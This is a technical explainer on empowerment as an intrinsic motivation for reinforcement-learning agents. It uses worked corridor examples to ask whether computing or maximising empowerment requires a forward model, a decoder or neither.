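# Does an agent that maximises empowerment need a forward model of its environment?

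## What is empowerment, and what would it mean to need a forward model?

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. The agent can be any animal, robot or program that acts and senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as an alternative to goals that designers tailor to each adaptive system. They were motivated by familiar cases: money lets a person do more things, high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and Othello players do well to seek positions that leave them many possible moves. They argued that an agent with no particular task still does well to keep its options open, and empowerment measures those options in bits.

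An agent's empowerment depends on what its actions would lead to, including actions it never takes. An agent that tries to increase its empowerment therefore seems to need a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Early researchers gave their agents one. Since 2015, others have trained agents to estimate and pursue empowerment from experience, without such a predictor. It is less obvious than it seems that these agents work without a model, and whether an agent needs one depends largely on what "need" means.

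### States, actions and bits

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a set of states and a set of actions. A state, s, includes everything about the present that affects the future. An action, a, is something the agent can do in one time step. The transition probability p(s' | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s' next, and these probabilities together are the environment's dynamics. A policy, π(a | s), gives the chance that the agent picks each action in each state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) calls this setting a controlled Markov process, which is the Markov decision process of reinforcement learning without the reward.

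The rest comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The entropy of a random variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one has learned Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

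I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero when the variables are independent, and I(X; Y) always equals I(Y; X). Finally, a channel is any process in which a sender chooses x and a receiver then gets y with probability p(y | x). The capacity of the channel is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing x can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Mutual information depends partly on p(x), how often the sender chooses each input, whereas capacity depends only on p(y | x). Klyubin and colleagues stress this point, which is central to whether an agent that maximises empowerment needs a forward model.

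### The definition

In their definition the sender and the receiver are the same agent at two different times. It sends by acting, the environment is the channel, and it receives through its own sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S' | s)

Here A is the action, S' is the state that follows, and p(a) ranges over every probability distribution over the actions available in s. Empowerment is zero if an agent has a hundred actions but the next state gives no information about which one it took. It is one bit if the agent can reliably bring about either of two states and tell them apart.

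The 2005 formula does not explicitly include the starting state, although the experiments in the same paper compute a separate value for each cell of a grid. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, add the state to the formula and explain why it matters. Suppose one lever opens the left door in one room and the right door in another, and a second lever does the opposite. An agent that cannot tell the rooms apart cannot predict or choose which door will open, so its empowerment is zero, while an agent that can tell them apart has one bit of empowerment in each room.

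One step is often too short a view. In the n-step form the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the receiver looks at the state after the last of them:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

When the dynamics are deterministic, each action sequence has exactly one outcome. The agent does best by spreading its choices evenly over the outcomes, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. On an infinite square grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stand still can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. That is 5 cells after one step and 61 after five, which gives a five-step empowerment of log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, five-step empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now choose where the box ended up as well as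 where it stood. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor readings, the value fell back to 5.93 bits everywhere, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive.

If noise gives an action several possible outcomes, counting no longer works and one has to search for the best p(a), usually with an iterative procedure called the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

### The corridor, and two ways to write the same number

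The running example is an agent in a cell near the middle of a long corridor. It can go left, go right, stay, or press a button on the wall. The button does nothing, so pressing it has the same result as staying. The four actions therefore lead to three distinguishable outcomes, and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, also from 2005, treats two such actions as a single "logical" action because the sensor readings can't distinguish them. Whether two actions count as one therefore depends on the sensor. Turning a page with the left or right hand has the same result if one only looks at the page, but different results if one also feels one's hands move. Similarly, if the corridor agent could hear the button click, it would have four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment.

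Mutual information comes in two equivalent forms, and the methods for computing empowerment divide largely according to which of them they use:

I(A; S' | s) = H(S' | s) − H(S' | A, s)

I(A; S' | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S', s)

The difference in the first line is large when the agent can reach many outcomes and each action determines which one it gets. Computing it requires knowledge of what follows from an action. The difference in the second line is large when the agent has many actions to choose from and the outcome reveals which one it took. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) calls the first line the forward form and the second the reverse form.

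Both forms can be calculated by hand for the corridor. If the agent goes left a third of the time, goes right a third of the time, and splits the remaining third evenly between staying and pressing the button, the three outcomes are equally likely, so H(S' | s) is 1.58 bits. Every action has a certain outcome, so H(S' | A, s) is zero and the difference is 1.58 bits. In the reverse form, the uncertainty about the action is about 1.92 bits, because there are four actions. An observer who finds the agent in its old cell cannot tell whether it stayed or pressed the button. This leaves 1 bit of uncertainty a third of the time, so H(A | S', s) is 0.33 bits and the difference is again 1.58. The definition includes a maximum because the result depends on how the agent chooses. If it chose evenly among its four actions, both forms would give only 1.5 bits, because it would choose the two actions with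 the same outcome half the time, making that outcome more likely than the others.

The two forms call for different conditional probabilities. To evaluate the forward form directly, one needs p(s' | s, a), which is a forward model. The reverse form needs p(a | s, s'), the probability that a particular action produced the observed change. A network that supplies this second quantity is a decoder; other names for it are discriminator, classifier and inverse model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a policy, a forward model and an inverse model are all conditional distributions that one can derive from a single joint distribution over actions and observations. Bayes' rule connects them here:

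p(a | s, s') = p(s' | s, a) p(a | s) / p(s' | s)

So the decoder still encodes the dynamics, but combined with the agent's own policy. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) saw a practical advantage in this, because one can train a network to guess the action from the outcome without calculating how likely each outcome is overall.

### Having control and using it

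E(s) is a property of a state. It measures how much the agent could do from there, whatever it actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that you have removed the agent's controller and are studying the empty shell of its body. A corridor agent that has always gone left still has 1.58 bits of empowerment.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the most information that any set of behaviours could carry from a state into the future, from effective empowerment, the information that one particular set of behaviours does carry. Its example is a hiker, who is in control at the summit, where many trails lead down, and is exerting control while descending one of them. The paper credits the distinction to Capdepuy's Hertfordshire doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action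 Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which calls the second quantity actualized empowerment. In the corridor, an agent that only goes left or right, each half the time, has an effective empowerment of 1 bit, while the potential empowerment of the cell is 1.58 bits. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so the effective empowerment of any set of behaviours an agent has learned is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment.

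Measuring empowerment is also a different job from seeking it. An agent that seeks it treats E(s) as a reward and looks for a policy that makes the discounted sum of future values large:

maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ E(sₜ), with γ between 0 and 1

Suppose the corridor ends in a wall. In the last cell, walking into the wall, staying and pressing the button all leave the agent where it is, so there are only two possible outcomes and empowerment is 1 bit. An agent there should step away from the wall. If it looks only one step ahead, it then has no further reason to move, because every interior cell has an empowerment of 1.58 bits. It also has no reason to act out the random mixture of left, right and staying that gives the 1.58. Salge and colleagues state explicitly that the distribution that achieves the capacity is different from the one that drives the agent. Mohamed and Rezende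 (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, likewise keep the capacity-achieving distribution for internal planning and train a separate policy for acting.

The agent may therefore need prediction to determine both how many options a state offers and which action leads to a state with more options. A method might use a forward model for one of these tasks but not the other.

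### Sequences, feedback and skills

In the n-step definition above, the agent picks all its actions in advance and carries them out without looking, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent chooses each action after seeing the current state. This makes no difference in a deterministic corridor, because an agent that knows where it started learns nothing by looking. But if each move fails one time in five, a closed-loop agent that wants to end up three cells to the right can keep stepping until it arrives and then stop. An open-loop agent can end up in different cells after the same sequence of actions, so its empowerment is lower.

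Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and would require much more computation. Gregor and colleagues built a grid world where feedback makes a large difference. The floor of a square room is a checkerboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Because valid moves sometimes fail, an agent that doesn't observe the results of its actions soon loses track of which colour it is on and ends up in that corner. For sequences of one to six actions, the exact open-loop empowerment inside the room is low and falls as the sequences get longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the safe corridor outside. Agents with closed-loop policies learned to cross the room.

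Feedback also complicates the formula. If the agent reacts to what it sees, then actions and observations share information partly because the observations shaped the actions, and plain mutual information counts that too. An agent that merely copied a flashing light would score well without controlling anything. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out Capdepuy's remedy, which replaces mutual information with directed information:

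I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next observation, O, when the earlier observations are already known. The rest of the total mutual information is the influence of observations on actions, which Abel and colleagues call the agent's plasticity.

Most recent methods take a different route to closed-loop empowerment. They train one policy π(a | s, z) that receives a code z as an extra input. Each value of z selects a different way of behaving, and each such behaviour is a skill. The code stays fixed while the agent reacts freely to what it sees, so z can play the part of the message. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, define potential empowerment in these terms:

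E(s₀) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

S₊ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely than distant ones. Without the maximum, the same expression is the effective empowerment of the set of skills in π. Papers differ on whether the sender's message is one action, a sequence of actions or a skill, and their numbers are comparable only if they make the same choice. Depending on that choice, a forward model may have to predict the outcome of a single action, of a sequence, or of running a whole skill.

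### Four things that "needing a model" could mean

In the weakest sense, needing a model means only that *the quantity depends on the dynamics*. This is true by definition, because E(s) is a function of the transition probabilities. If an electrician rewires the dead button so that it opens a hatch, the cell's empowerment rises to 2 bits even if the agent never finds out. But the agent does not need to have a model for this to be true. Klyubin and colleagues observed in 2005 that an experimenter can calculate empowerment from outside and use it to select among evolving agents, in which case "the agent need not know anything about empowerment".

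A second reading is that *the agent must sample the dynamics by acting*. It can then estimate averages over outcomes without knowing their probabilities, just as one can estimate the average roll of a loaded die by throwing it many times. Mohamed and Rezende use this approach to estimate a variational lower bound on the mutual information. The transition probability appears in the bound only as the distribution over which one takes an average, so the algorithm can use samples from the environment without computing how probable each outcome was. Sampling by intervention is not always necessary, however. *Keep Your Options Open* lists three ways to obtain the channel: probing it with independent random actions, computing a full model of it, or, under certain conditions, inferring it from observation alone.

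The third reading is the one most people have in mind: *the agent must hold a queryable model*. Such a model returns the likely result of an action the agent has not taken, without any acting in the world. The corridor agent could query it about the button and learn that pressing it changes nothing. A memory of past experience falls short of this, since it has no entry for an action the agent never tried. Richens and colleagues give a precise standard, under which a world model is any approximation P̂ of the transition probabilities whose error stays within a fixed bound:

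|P̂(s' | s, a) − P(s' | s, a)| ≤ ε

An agent that computes its empowerment from such a model also gets an approximation, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model will skew the estimate.

Last, needing a forward model could mean that *the agent's networks must come to contain an implicit model*, which is information about the dynamics in a policy or decoder that was not trained as a forward model. This is a claim about what training produces. An algorithm that never uses a forward model might still leave one in the weights, perhaps in a form the agent cannot query.

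How easy this last claim is to satisfy depends on what counts as a model, and researchers disagree about that. Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous and adopts a broad definition: a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports prediction or decisions. A decoder easily meets this definition. Richens and colleagues require transition probabilities and expressly exclude networks that merely represent the current state, such as one that encodes which cell the agent is in but not where "left" leads. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, take a position between these two. They argue that maximising empowerment leads agents to an implicit, control-centric model, one sufficient to tell which behaviour leads from a starting state to an outcome. Gregor and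 colleagues argue instead that "agents can often control an environment perfectly well without much *understanding*", and that trying to understand it may even distract from control.

### Agent-centric dynamics

On any reading, empowerment concerns only the part of the world that the agent's actions can affect. If a lamp in the corridor switches on and off at random in full view of the agent, the next observation includes the lamp's state, so H(S' | s) rises by 1 bit. The agent's actions don't affect the lamp, so H(S' | A, s) also rises by 1 bit, and the difference stays at 1.58 bits. Computing the forward form over whole observations would require modelling the lamp, even though its contribution cancels. A decoder can ignore the lamp because it gives no information about which action the agent took.

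Empowerment does require the agent-centric dynamics, meaning how the agent's actions change its later observations. These dynamics can include things the agent can't control, such as a door that opens and shuts on a timer and determines whether "right" works. Bastankhah and colleagues therefore divide the state into three parts: a controllable part, like the agent's position; an uncontrollable part that is relevant to control, like the door; and an irrelevant part, like the lamp. They prove that when the irrelevant part evolves on its own, at least one empowerment-maximising set of skills ignores it completely. Any policy that reacts to the lamp has a counterpart that doesn't react to it and leads to the same variety of controllable outcomes. The theorem doesn't rule out other optimal skills that do react to the lamp.

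An agent that models only what it controls may have far fewer states to distinguish. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) describes a maze with nine agents, where the learner controls one and the other eight move independently. If each agent can be in 100 positions, the maze has 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, configurations, but the learner has to distinguish only 100. From 3,000 samples, a method that infers actions from pairs of observations recovered the controlled agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the others. This was not an empowerment method, but it exploited the same structure. Models that generate the whole observation usually capture everything in it, including noise, as *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) notes. One can separate out the irrelevant part afterwards, but the model must first learn how it behaves.

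The horizon also limits how much of the dynamics the agent needs. To measure n-step empowerment at one state, it needs only the dynamics within n steps of that state, which is what Salge and colleagues mean when they call the measure local. An agent that travels in search of better states will need more of the dynamics. The agent-centric dynamics are also larger when the agent can affect more of its environment. They include the pushable box on the grid, and would include the eight other agents in the maze if the learner could push them aside.

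## How is empowerment computed with a forward model?

Researchers at first assumed that an agent guided by empowerment has a forward model. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a motivation of this kind "needs to have this forward model available within the agent". They wrote the model as p(s | a, r), the probability of a later sensor reading, s, given an action or action sequence, a, and the current state of the world, r. The corridor agent senses its own position, so its model is the same as p(s' | s, a).

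Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the model needs to cover only the states the agent can reach, but it must be causal. It must predict what happens when the agent chooses an action, which can differ from what usually accompanies that action. For example, someone who presses a lift button only when the lift is already arriving will overestimate the button's effect.

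Salge and colleagues treat how the agent obtains its model as a question outside the theory of empowerment. A designer can supply the model, or the agent can learn it by any technique that works. Most early studies supplied it. The 2014 study, for example, gave its agents an exact model of a block world inspired by Minecraft. An early exception was *Keep Your Options Open*, which used a Sony AIBO robot dog. The dog moved its head in a regular pattern so that the researchers could estimate how its movements changed its camera images.

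### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in the corridor

Once the agent has a model, it still has to find the p(a) that gives the largest mutual information. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm does this by repeatedly moving probability towards actions with distinctive outcomes:

1. **Query the model.** For every available action, obtain p(s' | s, a).
2. Give all the actions equal probability.
3. Average the predictions: p(s' | s) = Σₐ p(a) p(s' | s, a).
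4. Score each action by how far its own prediction departs from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s' | s, a) log₂ [p(s' | s, a) / p(s' | s)], summing over outcomes.
5. Take the average score, Σₐ p(a) d(a), as the current estimate of empowerment.
6. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and return to step 3. Stop when the estimate barely changes.

Only the first step queries the model. Everything after it is arithmetic on the answers.

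The four queries return the corridor's three outcomes. With equal probabilities, the agent ends up on the left and on the right a quarter of the time each, and in its starting cell half the time. Ending on either side scores log₂ (1 ÷ ¼), or 2 bits, and ending in the starting cell scores log₂ (1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. The average, weighted by probability, is 1.5 bits.

| Action | Predicted outcome | Starting p(a) | Score d(a) | p(a) × 2^d(a) | Updated p(a) |
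|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Cell to the left | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 | 1/3 |
| Right | Cell to the right | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 | 1/3 |
| Stay | Same cell | 1/4 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Press the button | Same cell | 1/4 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/6 |

After the update, the three outcomes are equally likely, so every action scores log₂ 3 and the estimate is 1.58 bits. Another round would multiply all four probabilities by the same factor and change nothing, so the algorithm stops.

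In a deterministic world one update is always enough, because it divides each action's probability by the probability of its outcome, which makes all the outcomes equally likely. Noise makes the search longer. If each move left or right fails one time in five and leaves the agent where it was, the estimate starts at 1.01 bits, rises to 1.04 after one update and approaches 1.05. By then the two moves have about 65 per cent of the probability, and the rest is divided between staying and pressing the button.

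An agent that wants to increase its empowerment also has to query the model about what it could do from each state that its actions lead to. Salge and colleagues describe a greedy controller that picks the action with the highest expected empowerment:

expected empowerment of a = Σ p(s' | s, a) E(s'), summing over next states

This is how the agent in the last cell of the corridor can tell that it should step away from the wall. Querying the model lets it compare the prospects of four actions while taking only one.

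### A million sequences for twenty-one cells

The amount of computation grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With four actions and ten steps, there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or 1,048,576. In the corridor, these lead to only 21 different cells, so the ten-step empowerment is log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits.

Running the model takes little of the computation, because it needs only 76 one-step predictions, four for each of the 19 cells that the agent might occupy before its final move. When the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can avoid listing the action sequences by working outwards one step at a time and noting which cells it can reach. This shortcut fails when the dynamics are noisy, because the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs a separate distribution over outcomes for every sequence.

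Salge and colleagues proposed in 2014 that an agent in a deterministic world could try a random sample of sequences in its model and count the distinct outcomes. If a random sequence leads to outcome s with probability p(s), then m samples find roughly this many of the possible outcomes:

number of outcomes − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ, summing over outcomes

Fifty samples will find nearly all of ten equally likely outcomes. But if one outcome has a 91 per cent probability and the other nine have 1 per cent each, fifty samples find only about 4.6 of the ten on average. The corridor is a bad case because only one of the million sequences reaches the far right-hand cell. Sampling therefore tends to miss the outcomes that take sustained effort to reach. Another approach, impoverished empowerment, keeps the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their end points.

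### Learning the model from experience

The simplest learned model is a table of counts. The agent records how often it took action a in state s, N(s, a), and how often s' followed, N(s, a, s'). It then estimates

p̂(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / N(s, a)

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) computes empowerment from a table like this to check a different estimator. Counting works only if the agent returns to the same states many times, but a swinging pendulum almost never has exactly the same angle and speed twice.

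Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, replaced the table with Gaussian processes, which predict a quantity from nearby examples and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. They trained one for each pair of action and state variable, to predict how much the action would change the variable. To look several steps ahead, they fed each average prediction back in as the next starting point.

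Continuous states add two difficulties. If an agent can choose its force with unlimited precision and nothing disturbs the result, each force has its own outcome and empowerment is infinite, so the model has to include noise. The sum over outcomes also becomes an integral with no simple solution. Jung and colleagues approximated it by Monte Carlo integration, drawing 200 random outcomes for each action sequence and calculating how probable each one would have been under every other sequence. The number of terms in each Blahut-Arimoto round is therefore proportional to the square of the number of sequences, and would be about 2 × 10¹⁴ for the corridor's million sequences.

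They kept the number of sequences between 125 and 243 by looking only three or five actions ahead and, in the harder tasks, holding each action for several simulation steps. They first tested the method on three simulated systems whose dynamics the agent knew:

- A pendulum hung from a motor too weak to lift it in one movement. The agent swung it back and forth, raised it and balanced it upright, almost as directly as a controller that they had optimised for the task.
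- A bicycle stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the failures were starts from which no rider could have recovered.
- An acrobot, which resembles a gymnast on a high bar who can bend only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it. One of its three actions was a balancing controller designed in advance, but this worked only very close to the handstand, so the agent still had to find its own way there.

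Jung and colleagues tested the learned model only on the pendulum. The agent started with no knowledge of the dynamics and retrained its model after every ten observations. It settled into balancing the pendulum after three episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, an established reinforcement learning algorithm that also learns a model, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely they divided the state space into a grid. RMAX did somewhat better in the end on the explicit objective it was built to optimise. Part of the difference in speed comes from the empowerment agent's Gaussian process model, which generalises between neighbouring states, unlike RMAX's grid. RMAX also had to find out where the goal was, whereas the empowerment agent had to learn only the dynamics.

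### Making the channel easy to solve

Much of this expense disappears if the final state is a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise. Communications engineers already know how to calculate the capacity of such a channel. They break it into independent channels, each with a gain gᵢ that expresses how strongly it carries the agent's influence relative to the noise, and then divide a limited amount of power among them:

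C = max Σ ½ log₂ (1 + gᵢPᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to at most P

Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, finds each channel's gain. Water-filling then assigns power to the channels, starting with the strongest. Neither step requires the agent to list its action sequences.

Salge and colleagues found in pendulum experiments that this method can rank states differently when the motor is stronger. For example, at a total power of 1, a state with a single channel of gain 4 has 1.16 bits of empowerment, and a state with two channels of gain 2 each has 1 bit. At a power of 4, the first has 2.04 bits and the second has 2.32. In some of their strong-motor settings, the pendulum stayed hanging at the bottom. The linear approximation also blurs abrupt changes, such as when an agent comes within reach of a box it can push.

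Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, used a similar shortcut with a neural network that outputs the mean and variance of the next state. They passed the mean and variance of the action through the same network to approximate p(s' | s) without averaging over sampled actions. The pendulum was again most empowered when upright and motionless. They knew the dynamics in that experiment and left learning them to future work.

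LatentGCE, the method that Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, introduced, learns a representation in which the linear formula should hold. One network, f, compresses the state or camera image into a short list of numbers, and another, g, does the same for an action sequence. A third network produces a matrix G that depends on the starting state. Training adjusts all three so that

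f(state after H steps) ≈ G(f(starting state)) × g(action sequence)

The training loss penalises errors in this prediction. It also penalises errors in a decoding network's reconstruction of the original states and actions from the outputs of f and g, because otherwise f and g could make prediction trivial by discarding all the information. The agent then computes the capacity from G, uses it as a reward to improve its policy, collects new experience and repeats. In simulation, this method stabilised an inverted pendulum that the agent observed only as images.

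LatentGCE learns a narrow forward model that predicts where a sequence ends but not the states along the way. Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but this depends on the learned channel being linear and Gaussian. The formula also assumes a fixed level of noise, while training leaves the scale of the compressed states free, so the number of bits depends partly on the scale the networks learn.

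### Combining a forward model with a decoder

All of these methods need p(s' | s), the average prediction over everything the agent might do, as well as the prediction for each action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this average usually much harder to learn than a decoder. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, avoided it by using a decoder and a forward model together. They estimate a variational lower bound on the mutual information:

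I(A; S' | s) ≥ average of [log q(a | s, s') − log ω(a | s)]

Here ω is the distribution from which the agent draws imagined actions, and q is the decoder's estimate of which action the agent drew. The bound gets closer to the true value as the decoder becomes more accurate.

In each round of training, the policy runs for a number of steps inside the forward model, which predicts the outcome of each action. At every state, the algorithm draws one action from ω, queries the model for the next state and checks how well q can recover the action. Because the model is differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in an action would alter the outcome and use this to improve ω and q together. It improves the policy in the same way, so the policy can pass through states of low empowerment to reach states of higher empowerment later.

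If the dynamics are unknown, Karl and colleagues first learn them from recorded observations and actions. They report that policies trained in such learned models consistently move agents into states where their actions have the most effect. The trained policy still uses the part of the model that infers the current state from observations, but it chooses actions without predicting future states. An agent may therefore need a forward model while it learns to seek empowerment, but not afterwards.

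### Predicting what a skill will do

A forward model can also predict the effect of a skill. This is the idea behind DADS, which Sharma and colleagues published in 2020. Alongside the skill policy π(a | s, z), a second network learns q(s' | s, z), the next state to expect while the agent is using that skill. Each time the agent moves, it receives the reward

log q(s' | s, z) − log [average of q(s' | s, z') over other randomly chosen skills z']

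The first term is high if the skill's result is predictable, and the second raises the reward if other skills would probably have led elsewhere. Suppose the corridor agent has two skills. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the network predicts each result with certainty, the probability of that result averaged over both skills is ½, and the reward is 1 bit. If both go left, the reward is zero. Training therefore favours skills that lead to different but predictable results.

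This is the forward form of mutual information with skills in place of actions, and it measures the effective empowerment of the skills the agent has. Zhao and colleagues describe the DADS objective as an approximation to a lower bound. Averaging over a sample of skills only approximates the true p(s' | s), so the estimate can be too high. The agent can plan by using the model to predict what its skills will do and choosing among them, but the model can't predict what the button does if no skill ever presses it.

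DADS predicts one step at a time. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) instead uses occupancy models, which give the probability of finding the agent in each state at a random later time if it follows a given skill. It trains them on recorded transitions by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the prediction for one state using the prediction for the next. The models can therefore evaluate skills that nobody used when collecting the data. The algorithm improves the skills until their effective empowerment approaches the potential empowerment of each state, then calculates the estimate from the same models. An occupancy model skips the intermediate steps, but it is still a forward model because it predicts a later state from a present state and a skill.

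### Scoring single actions

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, fits two transition models to an agent's experience, one that takes the action into account and one that doesn't. The agent is learning an ordinary task that has its own reward. Before each move, its policy proposes 256 actions. For each action, the first model predicts the next state, and the algorithm compares that state's probability under the two models. Actions with distinctive results score higher and are more likely to be chosen. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the scores affect the choice.

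The score is close to d(a) from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, computed for the actions the policy already favours. Kobayashi doesn't search for the best distribution, so the method rewards actions that have an identifiable effect but doesn't calculate how much control the state offers. Giving the scores more weight helped in a task where the agent had to find a goal, but made performance worse in one where the agent started with a pole balanced and only had to keep it up. In three simulated walking and running tasks, a version that varied the weight between episodes came first with the cheetah and second with the two-legged walker, but the unmodified policy finished ahead of it with the four-legged robot. The scores are useful for exploration, but an agent that already knows what to do may perform better without them.

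*Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a less detailed model. Its method first discovers which variables depend on which, then uses those dependencies as an abstract transition model to organise the agent's policies.

### When the model is wrong

An agent that computes empowerment from a model gets the empowerment it would have if the model were correct. If the corridor agent wrongly believes that one move in five fails, it will calculate 1.05 bits for its cell when the true value is 1.58.

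An agent's ignorance can lower its calculated empowerment just as noise does. Suppose one cell contains a machine that throws the agent to a random place whatever it does. An accurate model predicts the same spread of outcomes for every action, so empowerment there is zero. Now suppose the agent has never visited a second cell, and its model makes the same vague prediction for every action there. The calculation again gives zero, although actions in that cell may have different, predictable effects. Salge and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2014. The mistake is hard to correct because an agent that avoids cells with low estimated empowerment won't collect the observations that would improve its estimate.

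Jung and colleagues dealt with this by making the agent optimistic. When their model was uncertain about the result of an action, they raised the empowerment of the predicted state:

adjusted value = E + u × (log N − E)

N is the number of action sequences, so log N is the highest possible empowerment. The uncertainty, u, runs from 0, where the agent relies on its calculated empowerment, to 1, where it assumes the maximum. This sends the agent to unfamiliar places until it has learned enough about them. The fast learning on the pendulum is therefore partly due to this bonus for uncertainty, and not only to empowerment.

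Errors can just as easily make empowerment too high. If the agent enters the cell with the random machine four times, tries a different action each time and lands in four different places, a table of counts will treat each result as the certain outcome of its action. The computed empowerment is then 2 bits, even though the agent has no control in that cell. Predicting several steps ahead from average outcomes causes a milder form of the problem, because it ignores the uncertainty that builds up and so makes the results of different action sequences look easier to tell apart. Jung and colleagues considered this error negligible over the short horizons they used.

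A variational lower bound can overestimate an agent's real empowerment if its samples come from a learned model. The method of Karl and colleagues gives an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the agent's empowerment in the simulated world. If the model wrongly predicts that pressing the dead button opens a hatch, that estimate can exceed the agent's empowerment in the real corridor.

The effect of a model's errors on empowerment depends on what it mispredicts. If it mispredicts the random lamp in the same way for every action, the computed empowerment is still correct, but it may be wrong if the model mispredicts the button, even if it predicts the lamp perfectly. Ordinary training rewards accuracy over the whole observation, so a model can become more accurate overall without getting better at predicting the part that determines empowerment. In 2013 Salge and colleagues called it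 an open question which kinds of learned model best capture that part.

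## Can empowerment be estimated from experience alone?

An agent can also estimate its empowerment without a forward model, using a decoder that infers the agent's actions from what happened afterwards. The decoder doesn't have to be perfect.

### A bound from guessing the action

The starting point is the reverse form of mutual information:

I(A; S' | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S', s)

The agent can calculate the first term because it chooses the distribution of its own actions. This is an unusual advantage. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that the entropy of the variable the decoder has to guess is often unknown. The second term is harder to calculate because the true p(a | s, s') depends on the environment's dynamics.

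Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, showed in 2003 that an approximation will do. They were interested in noisy channels, such as the one a base station faces when several mobile phones transmit at once. Applied to empowerment, their method replaces p(a | s, s') with a decoder's estimate, q(a | s, s'), and keeps track of the difference:

H(A | S', s) = −average of log q(a | s, s') − average of log [p(a | s, s') / q(a | s, s')]

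Both averages run over the actions the agent takes and the outcomes that follow. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Putting this into the reverse form and dropping the divergence gives the variational lower bound:

I(A; S' | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s')

The bound is below the true value by exactly the divergence, so training the decoder to give more probability to the actions the agent took brings the bound closer to that value.

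Suppose the corridor agent chooses evenly among its four actions, so that H(A | s) is 2 bits. A perfect decoder recognises every move to the left or right. When the agent is still in its old cell, the decoder gives "stay" and "press the button" a probability of ½ each. A lopsided decoder might instead give them 0.9 and 0.1:

| Action taken | Perfect decoder: q | log₂ q | Lopsided decoder: q | log₂ q |
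|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.5 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Press the button | 0.5 | −1 | 0.1 | −3.32 |
| Average | | −0.5 | | −0.87 |
| **Bound (2 bits + average)** | | **1.5 bits** | | **1.13 bits** |

Compared with an even split, the lopsided decoder gains 0.85 bits when the agent stays and loses 2.32 bits when it presses the button. The agent does both equally often, so no other division of the probability would beat the even split on average.

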